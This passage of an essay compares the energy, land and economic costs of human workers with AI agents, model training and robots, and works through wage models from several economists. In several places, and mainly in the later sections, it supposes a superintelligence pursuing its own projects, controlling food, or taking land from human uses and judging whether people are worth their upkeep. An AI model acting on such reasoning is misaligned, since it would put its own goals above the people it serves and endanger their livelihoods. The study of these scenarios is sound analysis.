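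Studies of programming have been less favourable to AI. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, models were given problems from the USA Computing Olympiad and asked to correct their programs until they worked. GPT-4 caused 5 to 19 times as many emissions as human programmers. The smaller GPT-4o mini could match the humans' emissions when it succeeded, but it failed more often.

The results disagree partly because the studies define a finished task differently. Tomlinson and colleagues counted every page equally, regardless of quality, whereas a program has to pass its tests, and each failed attempt adds to the AI's total. Counting more of the human's energy use can also reverse the result. Over four hours of programming, the brain uses 0.08 kilowatt-hours, the whole body 0.4, and an American's whole way of life 34. An AI that used one kilowatt-hour on the same problem would use more than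 the brain or the body, but far less than the way of life.

### What agents use

Most of the AI that could replace an employee now works as an agent, a model that plans, uses tools, looks at the results and tries again. A study from the Korean university KAIST found that agents use over a hundred times as much energy as chatbots, as Pal (2026) reports in *AI's energy tax was already concerning*. Parolari (2026), in *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros*, gives the top figure as 136.5 times, and adds that expensive chips stay switched on while the agent waits for its tools. Multiplying a 0.34 watt-hour query by 136.5 would give 46 watt-hours, enough to power a human brain for more than two hours or a whole body for 28 minutes.

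Дорошенко's *ШІ працює вхолосту?* reports that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy consumption of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at up to 5.9 kilowatt-hours a day, with 96% of the resources going on rereading text the agent had already seen. The Thai news site Posttoday (2026) gives a range of 1.2 to 5.9 kilowatt-hours, up to 600 times as much as a chatbot.

A human body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so on these figures a programmer's agent uses between half as much energy as the programmer and two and a half times as much. Since the two use about the same amount, the more efficient one is whichever gets more done in a day. An agent can be much more efficient than a person if it finishes a week's work in an afternoon, or much less efficient if it spends the afternoon making no progress.

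Some of the energy that AI agents use seems avoidable. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford finding that agents working on code use 1,000 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as ordinary code reasoning and chat. Song (2026), in *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, tested six open-weight models on five software tasks, in set-ups ranging from a single query to a team of agents. On average, the teams used 6.36 times as much energy as the single query and took about six times as long, usually for little gain in accuracy. Of the 66 set-ups that offered the best available trade-offs, 59 used one agent or none, so a superintelligence that wanted to save energy would presumably avoid using a team when one agent could do the work.

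### Training a person, training a model

These comparisons leave out the energy used to train the worker. When an interviewer in India asked about AI's electricity use in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He mentioned 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. In his view, a fair comparison is between the energy a trained model and a trained person each need to answer a question, and he thought AI had probably caught up by that measure. The figures above support this for short answers, but the comparison is much closer for agents.

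A person running on 100 watts uses 17.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. That figure is slightly too high, since small children use less. If we count all the energy people use, at the world average of 2,300 watts per person, the total is about 400 megawatt-hours.

Training a model takes far more energy. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the chips averaged 40% of an H100's top speed and drew 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, the run used roughly 550 gigawatt-hours, about as much energy as there is in the food 31,000 people eat from birth to age 20.

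But a trained model, unlike a person, can be copied, so the energy used to train it can be divided among its copies. Once a model has run as 31,000 copies, each copy's share is less than the energy used in a person's upbringing. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models. If they all used one model that took as much training as Grok 4, each copy's share would be between 3 and 17 kilowatt-hours, at most about what a human body uses in a week.

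Models go out of date faster than people, which raises the break-even point. A person's 17.5 megawatt-hours might support 40 years of work, or 80,000 hours. A model replaced after a year would need nearly 300,000 copies running day and night to match the person's training energy per hour of work. Training compute has also grown about fivefold a year, so a newer model could need well over a million copies, and counting experiments and failed runs would raise that number further. Popular models could still run that many copies, but a specialized model with a few thousand users might not.

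I wouldn't put much weight on the 100 billion ancestors. Modern AI learned from text that people wrote, so if the energy used over evolution and history counts towards a person's total, it counts towards a chatbot's too.

### How fast the price is falling

All these comparisons are going out of date quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

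Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies charge a premium until others can match them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall each year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a far slower decline using 21,024 posted prices. Tracking the same models over time, as statistical agencies do with software, gives a fall of about 10% a year, and adjusting for quality makes it about 52%. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use more tokens, which offset the lower price of each token. The studies are broadly compatible because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye measure the price of last year's performance, which is the relevant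 figure for an employer who wants a fixed job done well enough. Zhu's last figure is closer to what customers pay to get a job done with the models they actually use, so it is more relevant to an employer who always wants the best model.

Neither measures energy. The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* warns that token prices may not reflect how much computing or electricity is used. Companies may be selling at a loss, or their profit margins may be shrinking. Epoch AI finds that chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, which on a logarithmic scale explains only about a sixth of a 13-fold yearly fall in price. Smaller models and better software probably account for much of the rest, and both save energy, but nobody has shown that the energy needed for a given answer falls 13-fold a year.

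The supply of machine thinking is growing quickly. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that frontier agents on the chips shipped through 2027 could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a more efficient open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could match the hours of 8 billion. These estimates measure hours, not finished work, and delays in building data centres could push them back. Li and Bye also wonder whether there will be enough demand for so many agents. If there isn't, machine time will be cheap, and people will lose the protection that comparative advantage gives them when machine hours are scarce.

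## Physical work: the energy cost of bodies and machines

Premise 4 of the replacement view is that machines could do physical work with fewer resources than people need. Muscles and motors both do mechanical work, which we can measure in joules, so thermodynamic efficiency is more useful here than it was for thinking. The simplest comparison is of how much work a person and a machine would each get from the same amount of sunlight.

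### From sunlight to work

The energy people use for physical work comes from sunlight through crops, food and muscle, and the largest loss occurs in the crop. Only about half of the energy in sunlight is in the visible range that drives photosynthesis. After further losses inside the plant, at most 4.6% of the sunlight's energy can become plant matter in crops such as wheat and 6.0% in crops such as maize, according to Slattery and Ort (2021) in *Photosynthetic Efficiency Improvement*. Real crops in good conditions convert about 2% and 3% respectively, according to *Improving crop yield potential*. People then harvest only part of the plant, estimated at about 60% for a modern grain crop in *Recent advances in understanding photosynthesis*.

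*A Comparison of Methodological Approaches to Measuring Cycling Mechanical Efficiency* (Matomäki, Linnamo and Kyröläinen, 2019) tested 14 active people on exercise bikes. They burned about 750 watts to deliver 150 watts to the pedals, an efficiency of 20.0%. Subtracting what they would have burned sitting still raises the figure to 23.4%. The lower figure is the right one for comparing workers, because a body can't switch off its resting energy use. Multiplying 2%, 0.6 and 20% shows that about 0.24% of the sunlight on a good wheat field could end up as work.

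A machine can use a solar panel, a battery and a motor instead. Commercial panels are now just under 25% efficient (Philipps and Warmuth, *Photovoltaics Report*, 2026). *Utility-Scale Battery Storage* (2025), from the US national energy laboratory NLR, assumes that a large battery returns 85% of the electricity put into it. If we assume a round figure of 90% for the motor's efficiency, 19% of the sunlight becomes work. That is about 80 times the figure for wheat.

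Both chains perform worse in practice than these figures suggest, because fields stand empty for part of the year and solar farms leave gaps between their rows of panels. In *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021) found that more than 600 large solar farms typically turned only 4.1% to 5.6% of the sunlight on their land into electricity. They also calculated average crop yields, weighted towards the biggest producers, and put maize at 2,640 kilocalories per square metre a year, or about 3.1 kilowatt-hours.

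The table covers one square metre of land over a year, assuming 1,500 kilowatt-hours of sunlight and a solar farm that captures 5% of it.

| Kilowatt-hours per square metre a year | Person eating maize | Machine on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Food or electricity | 3.1 | 75 |
| After the battery | – | 64 |
| Mechanical work | 0.6 | 57 |

The machine gets about 93 times as much work from the land as a person eating maize would. The ratio would be nearly 180 for wheat and about 55 for sugar beet, the staple with the most calories per square metre. Even if a robot's gears and joints wasted half the energy, it would still do about 50 times as much work as someone eating maize.

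People don't have to live on crops, though. Leger and colleagues studied a way to make food by using solar electricity to turn carbon dioxide from the air into a fuel such as methanol, then feeding the fuel to bacteria. Up to 0.4% of the sunlight would end up in edible protein, about twice the figure for maize, which would halve the machine's lead. But the process starts with electricity that a motor could have used directly, and people couldn't live on purified protein alone. Eating the bacteria whole would save more energy but could cause gout.

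### Counting the whole worker

A labourer also burns food when not working. Someone delivering 75 watts of work would burn about 430 watts, by Matomäki and colleagues' figures. If they worked like this for eight hours a day and burned 100 watts for the other 16, only 12% of the day's food energy would become work. Using 12% instead of 20% raises the machine's advantage over the maize-fed labourer from 93-fold to more than 150-fold.

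Most physical jobs need very little mechanical work. Making a bed or wiring a socket mainly requires putting things in the right place, and a robot may use plenty of energy just standing and moving its arms. For these jobs, energy used per hour of labor is a better measure than joules of mechanical work delivered.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), which models an economy without human workers, the researcher Damon Binder assumes that a humanoid robot draws about 1,000 watts. A server in the model draws 12 kilowatts and has about 30 times the computing power of a human brain, by Carlsmith's middle estimate, so a robot that needs as much computing power as one brain uses another 400 watts. The total is 1,400 watt-hours per hour of work. A human body uses 438 watt-hours per hour of work, including the energy it uses on nights and weekends. Measured by the energy that reaches the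 worker, the person is about three times as efficient as the robot.

The robot still needs less land per hour of work, because solar farms capture much more energy than crops do from the same area. A person using 100 watts needs 285 square metres of maize for a year's food, and more if they eat meat. The robot and its computer, running continuously on stored power, need about 190 square metres of solar farm. Since the robot works 8,760 hours a year and the person 2,000, the robot uses between a sixth and a seventh as much land per hour. This advantage is much smaller than the one in mechanical work, and it would halve if the robot took twice as long for each task.

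These figures leave out the energy needed to make the machines. Making the solar panels adds little. Philipps and Warmuth report that a solar installation takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it and lasts about 20 years, so manufacturing uses roughly 5% of its output. Building the robot could add more. Suppose that it took 17.5 megawatt-hours, as much energy as a person eats by the age of 20, and that the robot ran continuously for five years. Its construction would then add 0.4 kilowatt-hours to each hour of work. The food a person eats by the age of 20, spread over an 80,000-hour career, adds 0.22 kilowatt-hours per hour. A robot that wore out sooner would add more energy per hour, and so would repairs.

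However, farmers burn diesel and use energy-intensive fertilizer, and food then needs transport, refrigeration and cooking. If all this took a little over twice as much energy as the food contains, it would cancel the person's threefold advantage in energy per hour. Food in rich countries probably takes more than that. But much of the energy comes from fuel burned directly, which is worth less than the same amount of electricity, so a direct comparison somewhat understates the person's efficiency.

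### What robots can do now

Limited ability, rather than energy use, keeps today's robots out of most jobs. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most can't do much useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Robots with narrower jobs sell far better. Factories bought about 570,000 robotic arms, mostly to make electronics and cars, and households bought most of the 33 million wheeled robots, chiefly as vacuum cleaners. Four-legged robots, which companies use for inspection and security, reached about 81,000.

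Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, as Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. They were limited to repetitive jobs because they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Newer systems learn from recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. Binder concludes that robots are limited more by their control than by their bodies. The work people do with remotely controlled mechanical arms supports this, including handling radioactive material since the late 1940s and performing surgery.

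Hands may be an exception. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such hands could triple the number of precision gears a robot needs. But they note that software has often made up for crude hardware, and that warehouse work doesn't require full dexterity.

Prices for humanoid robots vary widely. Binder puts current models in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A $300,000 robot that found useful work for only 2,000 hours a year would take five years, and it might not last that long. Hardly any humanoids have done a full-time job, so there is little evidence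 about how quickly they wear out.

Batteries are another limitation. A robot that draws 1,000 watts from a two-kilowatt-hour battery would have to recharge or swap it every two hours. Ten kilograms of body fat hold about 100 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a human body for 40 days.

### Where bodies might be cheaper

Human bodies are most likely to compete with machines in places that are hard on machines. In a tropical rainforest, a robot needs sealed joints, cooling, cleaning, spare parts, a power supply and a radio link, and falling trees and mudslides keep damaging it. A person can eat food grown nearby, keep working while small wounds heal, and find a way around a fallen tree. By this argument, a person would cost far less over a lifetime than a robot that could do the same range of jobs, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

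We can test this with invented but plausible numbers. The robots below use 1.4 kilowatt-hours per hour, including computing. Electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour in the factory and $1 in the forest, where someone has to bring in generators or solar panels.

| | Price | Lifespan | Repairs per year | Hours per year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | $30,000 | 5 years | $3,000 | 8,000 | $1.27 |
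| Forest, cheap robot | $30,000 | 1 year | $30,000 | 2,000 | $31 |
| Forest, today's prices | $200,000 | 1 year | $200,000 | 2,000 | $201 |

The cheap robot would cost about ten times as much as a forest worker paid $3 an hour, and the expensive one 67 times as much. A worker paid $30 an hour would cost about the same as the cheap robot. So human workers would be cheaper by orders of magnitude only at today's robot prices and very low wages.

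The low-paid worker's advantage also depends on robots staying fragile. If the cheap robot lasted four years in the forest, worked 6,000 hours a year and needed $3,000 of repairs annually, it would cost $3.15 an hour, almost the same as the worker. It would have to be much sturdier than the robots in the other forest examples, but building it would require no new physics.

The competing machine also doesn't have to be as versatile as a person. Companies could send drones to survey the forest and tracked vehicles to carry loads, leaving very few jobs that need a humanoid. They could also build a road. Binder makes a similar point about factories, where engineers designed today's processes around human hands and could redesign them around machines. These changes have to save enough to justify the work, so they are more likely for a large mine than for a few scattered repairs.

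Harsh surroundings sometimes favour machines. People already send remote-controlled machines to the sea floor and into radioactive areas because keeping a person alive there is so difficult. The argument for using human bodies is strongest in places where they do well and machines don't, such as warm, wet, muddy ones.

Human bodies have the advantage of being made from common elements. Food supplies what a child needs to grow and an adult needs to heal, whereas a robot needs copper wire, chips and 20 to 40 precision gear units. But a broken arm takes weeks to mend and a lost one never grows back, while a technician with the right parts can replace a robot's arm the same day. Raising a new worker takes about 20 years. If factories could make robots much faster than that, robots could soon outnumber people even if they were less efficient.

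### How fast robots could multiply

Suppose one robot design uses twice as much energy as another for the same work, but robots of that design can be doubled in number every year instead of every two years. If both start with 1,000 robots, after six years there will be 64,000 of the wasteful kind and 8,000 of the efficient kind. The wasteful robots will use 16 times as much energy in total but do eight times as much work. An AI that wanted to increase output quickly would choose them if it had enough energy to run them.

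Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months. Denain and Rivière don't expect that pace to last, because production started from almost nothing and reflects little real demand. They consider what might happen if demand surged because robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, with human engineers and managers still in charge. New factories take at best six to nine months to build in China, and often two years or more in the West. The current supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think that three years after the surge, 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible.

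Billions of people do physical work, so that would still be a small addition. Annual production would have to double 16 times to go from 16,000 humanoids to a billion, which would take eight years at the recent pace and 16 years at one doubling a year. Until then, an AI that needed many physical workers would find people useful simply because they already existed.

Growth could speed up once robots build other robots. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates by how much, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, such as the ore, electricity and machinery that go into steel. It replaces human labour in these tables with robots and computing, then calculates the fastest the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. With present production methods, output would double in about a year.

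Robots and chips are a small part of what such an economy has to build. Even if both cost ten times as much, output would double in just over two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Binder also allows for worse ore and construction delays, but neither changes the result much. Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth more, with output doubling closer to every two years than every year.

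Solar power has this effect because it takes so much energy and equipment to build. An energy supply can't grow faster than it replaces the energy used to make it. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder calculates that a solar power industry using present methods would need 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, longer than any other industry in the comparison. That alone would prevent the economy from doubling in less than about 13 months.

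Most of the material in a modern solar panel helps it survive decades outdoors. Binder therefore sketches a lighter system meant to last only a year. Even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, it could generate as much energy in about ten days as it took to build. After allowing for factories and transport, Binder finds that energy would no longer prevent a doubling time of between ten days and a month. The calculation covers only energy supply and relies on panels that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and could easily take more time to double.

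Other estimates are also shorter than a year. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, which allows for faster production methods, gives four to eight months. Shulman suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that a few months could be conservative, since some complex living things copy themselves in days. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an analysis from the research group Forethought, uses biology as an upper limit on the speed. A reader rightly objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. But the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours, don't have to make anything like a power line or a computer chip, so their speed is weak evidence about how quickly an economy could copy all its parts.

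Binder expects the first doubling to take several years, because today's economy has too few machine tools and almost no autonomous robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and two more to double again. During that time, robot builders would compete for construction workers, and factories might hire more people.

Commenters on the first part of the series raised two other obstacles. One argued that chip production might be especially hard to expand, however much companies spent on it. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary equipment to hold growth back much, but admitted to not having studied the question in detail. Another commenter asked who would buy so many goods. Finding enough buyers is a serious problem for an economy that serves human customers, though rival governments might buy almost unlimited numbers of weapons. A superintelligence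 pursuing its own projects wouldn't need customers.

The calculations all assume that AI can already do every job in the supply chain, including the repairs and awkward manual tasks that today's humanoids mostly can't do. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables describe how fast steel and machinery can multiply without human workers and can't be used to predict when machines will be able to manage without them.

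If machines could, fast growth would soon make efficiency important again. Raising energy use from today's 2,300 watts per person to Shulman's million would take about nine doublings, or nine years if it doubled every year. Once the economy was capturing all the sunlight it could on Earth, an AI could add robots only by using energy or land more efficiently, or by taking energy or land from other uses, such as growing food for people.

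## Whether a person's work would cover their upkeep

When energy or land is scarce, feeding a worker means running fewer machines. If only output matters, a worker is worth feeding only when their work saves more machine time than the same resources could have provided. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) offers the clearest way to value that saving. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, doesn't ask whether people would earn enough to live on, but we can answer that by adding their upkeep to the model.

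### The value of the compute a person saves

Restrepo starts with an economy that has AGI, so compute can do any kind of work, with the help of robots where necessary. Each kind of work has a number α (alpha), which is how many units of compute it takes to match one person. The total amount of that work, *X*, is

*X* = *L* + *q*/α,

where *L* is the number of people doing it and *q* is the compute assigned to it. If α is 10, then 40 units of compute do as much as four people. Restrepo also assumes that the total amount of compute, *Q*, keeps growing without limit, while the number of people doesn't.

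Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless it gets more of that work or pays ever more for it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, growing food, advancing science and keeping order. Other work is supplementary, such as hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics. People may value it, but the economy can grow without more of it.

Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI built all the power stations and people did all the repairs. With more compute, AI could build a thousand times as many power stations, but the number of people available to repair them would stay the same. The price of a repair would rise until it was worth using some compute for repairs too. Ricardo's law allows this, because a very large country that trades with a small one can end up making both goods, and the large country's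 costs then set their relative prices.

From then on, a worker who does bottleneck work is worth exactly as much as the compute they save:

*W* = *A* × CEU

Here *W* is the wage and *A* is the extra output from one more unit of compute, which is also what a unit of compute costs to rent. CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the amount of compute needed to replace the person at whichever of their tasks needs the most. If it took 2 units to replace someone as a bookkeeper and 10 to replace them as a plumber, and each unit produced $5 an hour, they would earn $10 an hour as a bookkeeper or $50 an hour as a plumber.

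If all work is a bottleneck and *H* people have the same skills, total output is *A* × (*Q* + CEU × *H*), and labour's share is CEU × *H* / (*Q* + CEU × *H*). The table shows what happens to 100 such plumbers as compute grows.

| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $50 | 50% |
| 99,000 | $500,000 | $50 | 1% |
| 999,000 | $5 million | $50 | 0.1% |

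The plumbers earn the same in every row, but their share of output falls towards zero because compute produces almost all of the added output. Restrepo thinks computing capacity could eventually grow from about 10^21 operations per second to 10^54. Even if each brain performs 10^18 operations per second, the top of Restrepo's range, 8 billion people would add less than a trillionth of a trillionth to that.

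People might keep some supplementary work to themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as the main finding, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. Workers in such jobs earn less than *A* × CEU, since otherwise replacing them would save money. Restrepo treats even the human touch as something enough compute could make up for, and asks whether you would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. The example is persuasive for medicine, but less so for a concert, where the audience is paying to see a particular person.

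Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they produced more there than they added to the AI economy, moving would raise total output, so in a competitive market they would already have moved. This reasoning applies to workers as a group, so people with particular skills could still lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, whereas a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AGI to increase the supply of both.

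### The replacement condition

Let *U* be a person's upkeep for each hour they work, measured in the same units as their wage. The person is worth keeping for output alone only if

*A* × CEU > *U*.

If whoever controls the resources could use them to run more compute instead, we can write the condition in watts. Suppose the person's upkeep takes *P* watts around the clock and each unit of compute takes *e* watts. The upkeep could then run *P*/*e* units of compute all year. The person saves CEU units, but only for the fraction of the year *h* that they spend working. They are worth keeping if *h* × CEU is more than *P*/*e*, or

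*h* × CEU × *e* > *P*.

The person's work covers their upkeep only if the machines that would replace them use more power, averaged over the year, than the person does. The value of compute, *A*, has dropped out of the comparison. Making compute more valuable doesn't help the person here, because it makes the alternative use of their food more valuable too.

For example, suppose that replacing someone takes 10^16 operations per second, the bottom of Restrepo's range for a brain, and that the necessary software exists. The data centre described in the section on thinking needs about 1,600 watts for every 10^15 operations per second. The person works 2,000 hours a year, or 23% of the time.

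| | Today's data centre | Machines 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed to replace the person at work | 16,000 watts | 16 watts |
| Power saved, averaged over the year | 3,650 watts | 3.65 watts |
| Power the person's body uses | 100 watts | 100 watts |
| Worth keeping for output alone? | yes | no |

The person passes the first test by a factor of 36 and fails the second by a factor of 27. They would break even against a machine that used 438 watts to do the same work.

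But growing 100 watts of food takes much more land than generating 100 watts of electricity. A year's food for one person takes about 285 square metres of maize, and a solar farm with a battery on the same land would supply about 2,100 watts. If land is the scarce resource, the person's work has to save at least 2,100 watts. The work of the person in the first column still would, but not once machines became twice as efficient.

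Comparing watts also leaves out the cost of the chips. At the earlier estimate of $1.30 an hour for each H100's worth of computing, this worker would save $13 an hour, or $26,000 a year. That is far more than the poorest people in the world live on, but less than most full-time workers in the US earn.

As with the 100-watt floor, the condition matters for people who live on wages alone, and for everyone if an AI controls the food.

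### When compute becomes cheap

Whether wages cover upkeep at market prices depends on *A*. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) asks what would make compute worthless. Suppose solving a problem is worth 1, and an AI solves it with probability *z*. Turning a vague need into a task the AI can attempt costs *C*, which covers specifying the job, supplying data and arranging to check the result. If *z* is 0.9 and *C* is 0.3, firms profit from creating tasks until compute is scarce and its rental price settles at 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. People then earn something for the compute they save. If *C* is as high as *z*, nobody creates more tasks. Spare machines stand idle, the price of compute falls to zero, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs.

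Garicano concludes that AI will replace people, as engines replaced horses, only if three conditions all hold: AI can work without a person involved, there is more compute than tasks for it, and new tasks are expensive to create. Radiology doesn't yet meet the first condition. AI matched radiologists on some tests years ago, but hospitals still want a person to take responsibility for each scan, and radiologists' pay is at a record high.

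A superintelligence would probably be good at turning vague needs into clear tasks. On Garicano's account, this would keep compute valuable and wages above zero, but wages above zero can still be far too low to cover a person's upkeep. The worker in the second column of the table would save compute that somebody wanted, but would use up far more than they saved.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens to wages on the way to full automation. They start from the idea that machines and people need each other. As Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, puts it, hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing they take. Machines can do the fraction Φ (phi) below a certain line, and only people can do the rest. With *K* units of machinery and *L* workers, labour stays scarce, and better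 paid than machines, as long as

*K*/Φ > *L*/(1 − Φ).

The left side is the amount of machinery for each automated task, and the right side is the number of workers for each task that still needs them. As automation spreads, the left side falls and the right side rises. They become equal when Φ = *K*/(*K* + *L*). With one unit of machinery per worker, that happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten units per worker, it happens at 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond that point, some people work alongside machines on tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns only what a unit of machinery earns.

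Wages therefore rise and then fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of machinery per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Workers in that economy could see their pay rise through most of the automation and reasonably expect it to keep rising. Rising wages today are weak evidence about wages after AGI.

More machinery moves the threshold further away, so the result is a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated several versions:

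- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep growing.
- If they take over everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough new machinery to make people scarce again.

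They then added a resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, and gave it a 10% share of the economy. Even with the slow 1% rate, wages peaked after about ten years, and labour stopped being scarce after 25 years. This version is especially bad for workers because it doesn't require AGI. There are always some tasks that only people can do, but the shortage of the fixed resource stops investment from keeping up.

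Phil Trammell objects to the size of the predicted wage collapse. Korinek and Suh estimate how low wages would go by holding some features of today's economy fixed while machines become perfect substitutes for people. Trammell argues that holding other features fixed would be just as reasonable and could give almost any wage. If he is right, the model is better evidence that wages could fall suddenly than that they would fall below what a person needs to live.

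How suddenly pay falls also depends on what limits automation. Restrepo expects gradual changes if the limit is compute, because machines take over each task only when it becomes worth using compute on it. If the limit is software and there is plenty of compute, pay can drop as soon as someone writes the right program, while people whose work can't yet be automated earn a temporary premium. Lichtenberg sees a similar premium today among construction workers on data centres, who earn about 32% more than those on other sites. But a building boom would raise their pay even if AI weren't replacing other workers.

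*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the years to 2030 and leaves out advances in robotics. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Pay for cognitive work ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay for other work ends up 34% higher. These figures don't revise the 2024 result, which is about an economy where machines can do nearly everything.

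### Barnett's forecast and its critics

In an Epoch AI essay, Matthew Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He treats AGI as a huge increase in the number of workers. In the short run, AI workers might multiply much faster than the equipment they need, since the world's supply of compute doubles every few years and nobody could double the US railway network that quickly. In the long run, even unlimited investment couldn't create more land.

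To show the long-run effect, Barnett uses a standard formula for output. With *T* for land and *Z* for technology, it is

output = *Z* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *T*^*c*,

where *L* now includes AI workers and *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. If *L* and *K* both grow *x*-fold while land and technology stay the same, output grows by less than *x*, and wages change by a factor of *x*^(−*c*).

The size of the fall depends heavily on *c*, the share of income that goes to landowners. If *c* were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in workers and equipment would only halve wages, and cutting them by 95% would take a ten-trillion-fold increase. If *c* were 0.5, a 400-fold increase would cut wages by 95%. The share is small today, and mining makes up only 1.2% of the US economy, according to Forethought. But it could rise if land and energy became the main things an AI economy lacked.

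Better technology could also make up for the shortage. Barnett expects it to do so for years, perhaps after AGI arrives, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stopped improving, wages would fall towards the cost of running an AI worker, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person. This is a good argument that wages can't rise forever, but it doesn't show when they would stop rising. The 20-year odds depend on the short-run argument, which Barnett is much less sure about.

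Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, replied that Barnett should have modelled AI as capital. Power looms and trains also replaced workers, yet wages rose as machines accumulated. Crawford expects AI to replace workers faster in some jobs than in others. It might replace call-centre workers quickly, while licensing, the danger of mistakes and patients' wish for human contact could keep doctors in work for a long time. Other people would move up to managing teams of AIs, and eventually humanity would act as a board of directors for the whole economy.

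Even if AI counts as capital, the question is still whether it needs a person to operate it, as a loom did. AGI, as Barnett defines it, can do every task, including new ones and the management jobs that Crawford expects people to move into. Crawford has a stronger case on timing, because it is hard to infer from a definition of AGI when machines will actually be doing everything.

Trammell gives a more technical reply and concedes more to Barnett. Some people ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell answers that a kilowatt-hour would then produce something valuable, so power companies could charge a lot for it. The robot would be cheap to run only if electricity stayed cheap, and a worker's pay need not fall just because power companies were making large profits.

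In Trammell's analysis, full automation reliably lowers wages if machines are very close substitutes for people and if doubling all the workers and machines less than doubles output, as happens when land is scarce. Without the second condition, adding robots is like adding people, and each worker can still have as many tools as before.

Wages could also fall if investors could earn more from other investments than from equipping workers. Suppose a tractor raises a farmer's output, but the same steel would produce more in a fully automated factory. Investors would put the steel in the factory, leaving the farmer with worse tools. Barnett replied that Trammell's two conditions were almost exactly the ones in the essay. Trammell thought this shift of capital also mattered, and that it might make Trammell more pessimistic than Barnett about wages.

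Neither has changed position much since. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, still expect full automation to make wages collapse, "potentially below subsistence level", but give no new odds. Trammell wrote for Forethought in March 2026 that wages rise in the most straightforward models but could fall to zero. He added that labour's share of income will probably approach zero either way.

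### Engines and horses

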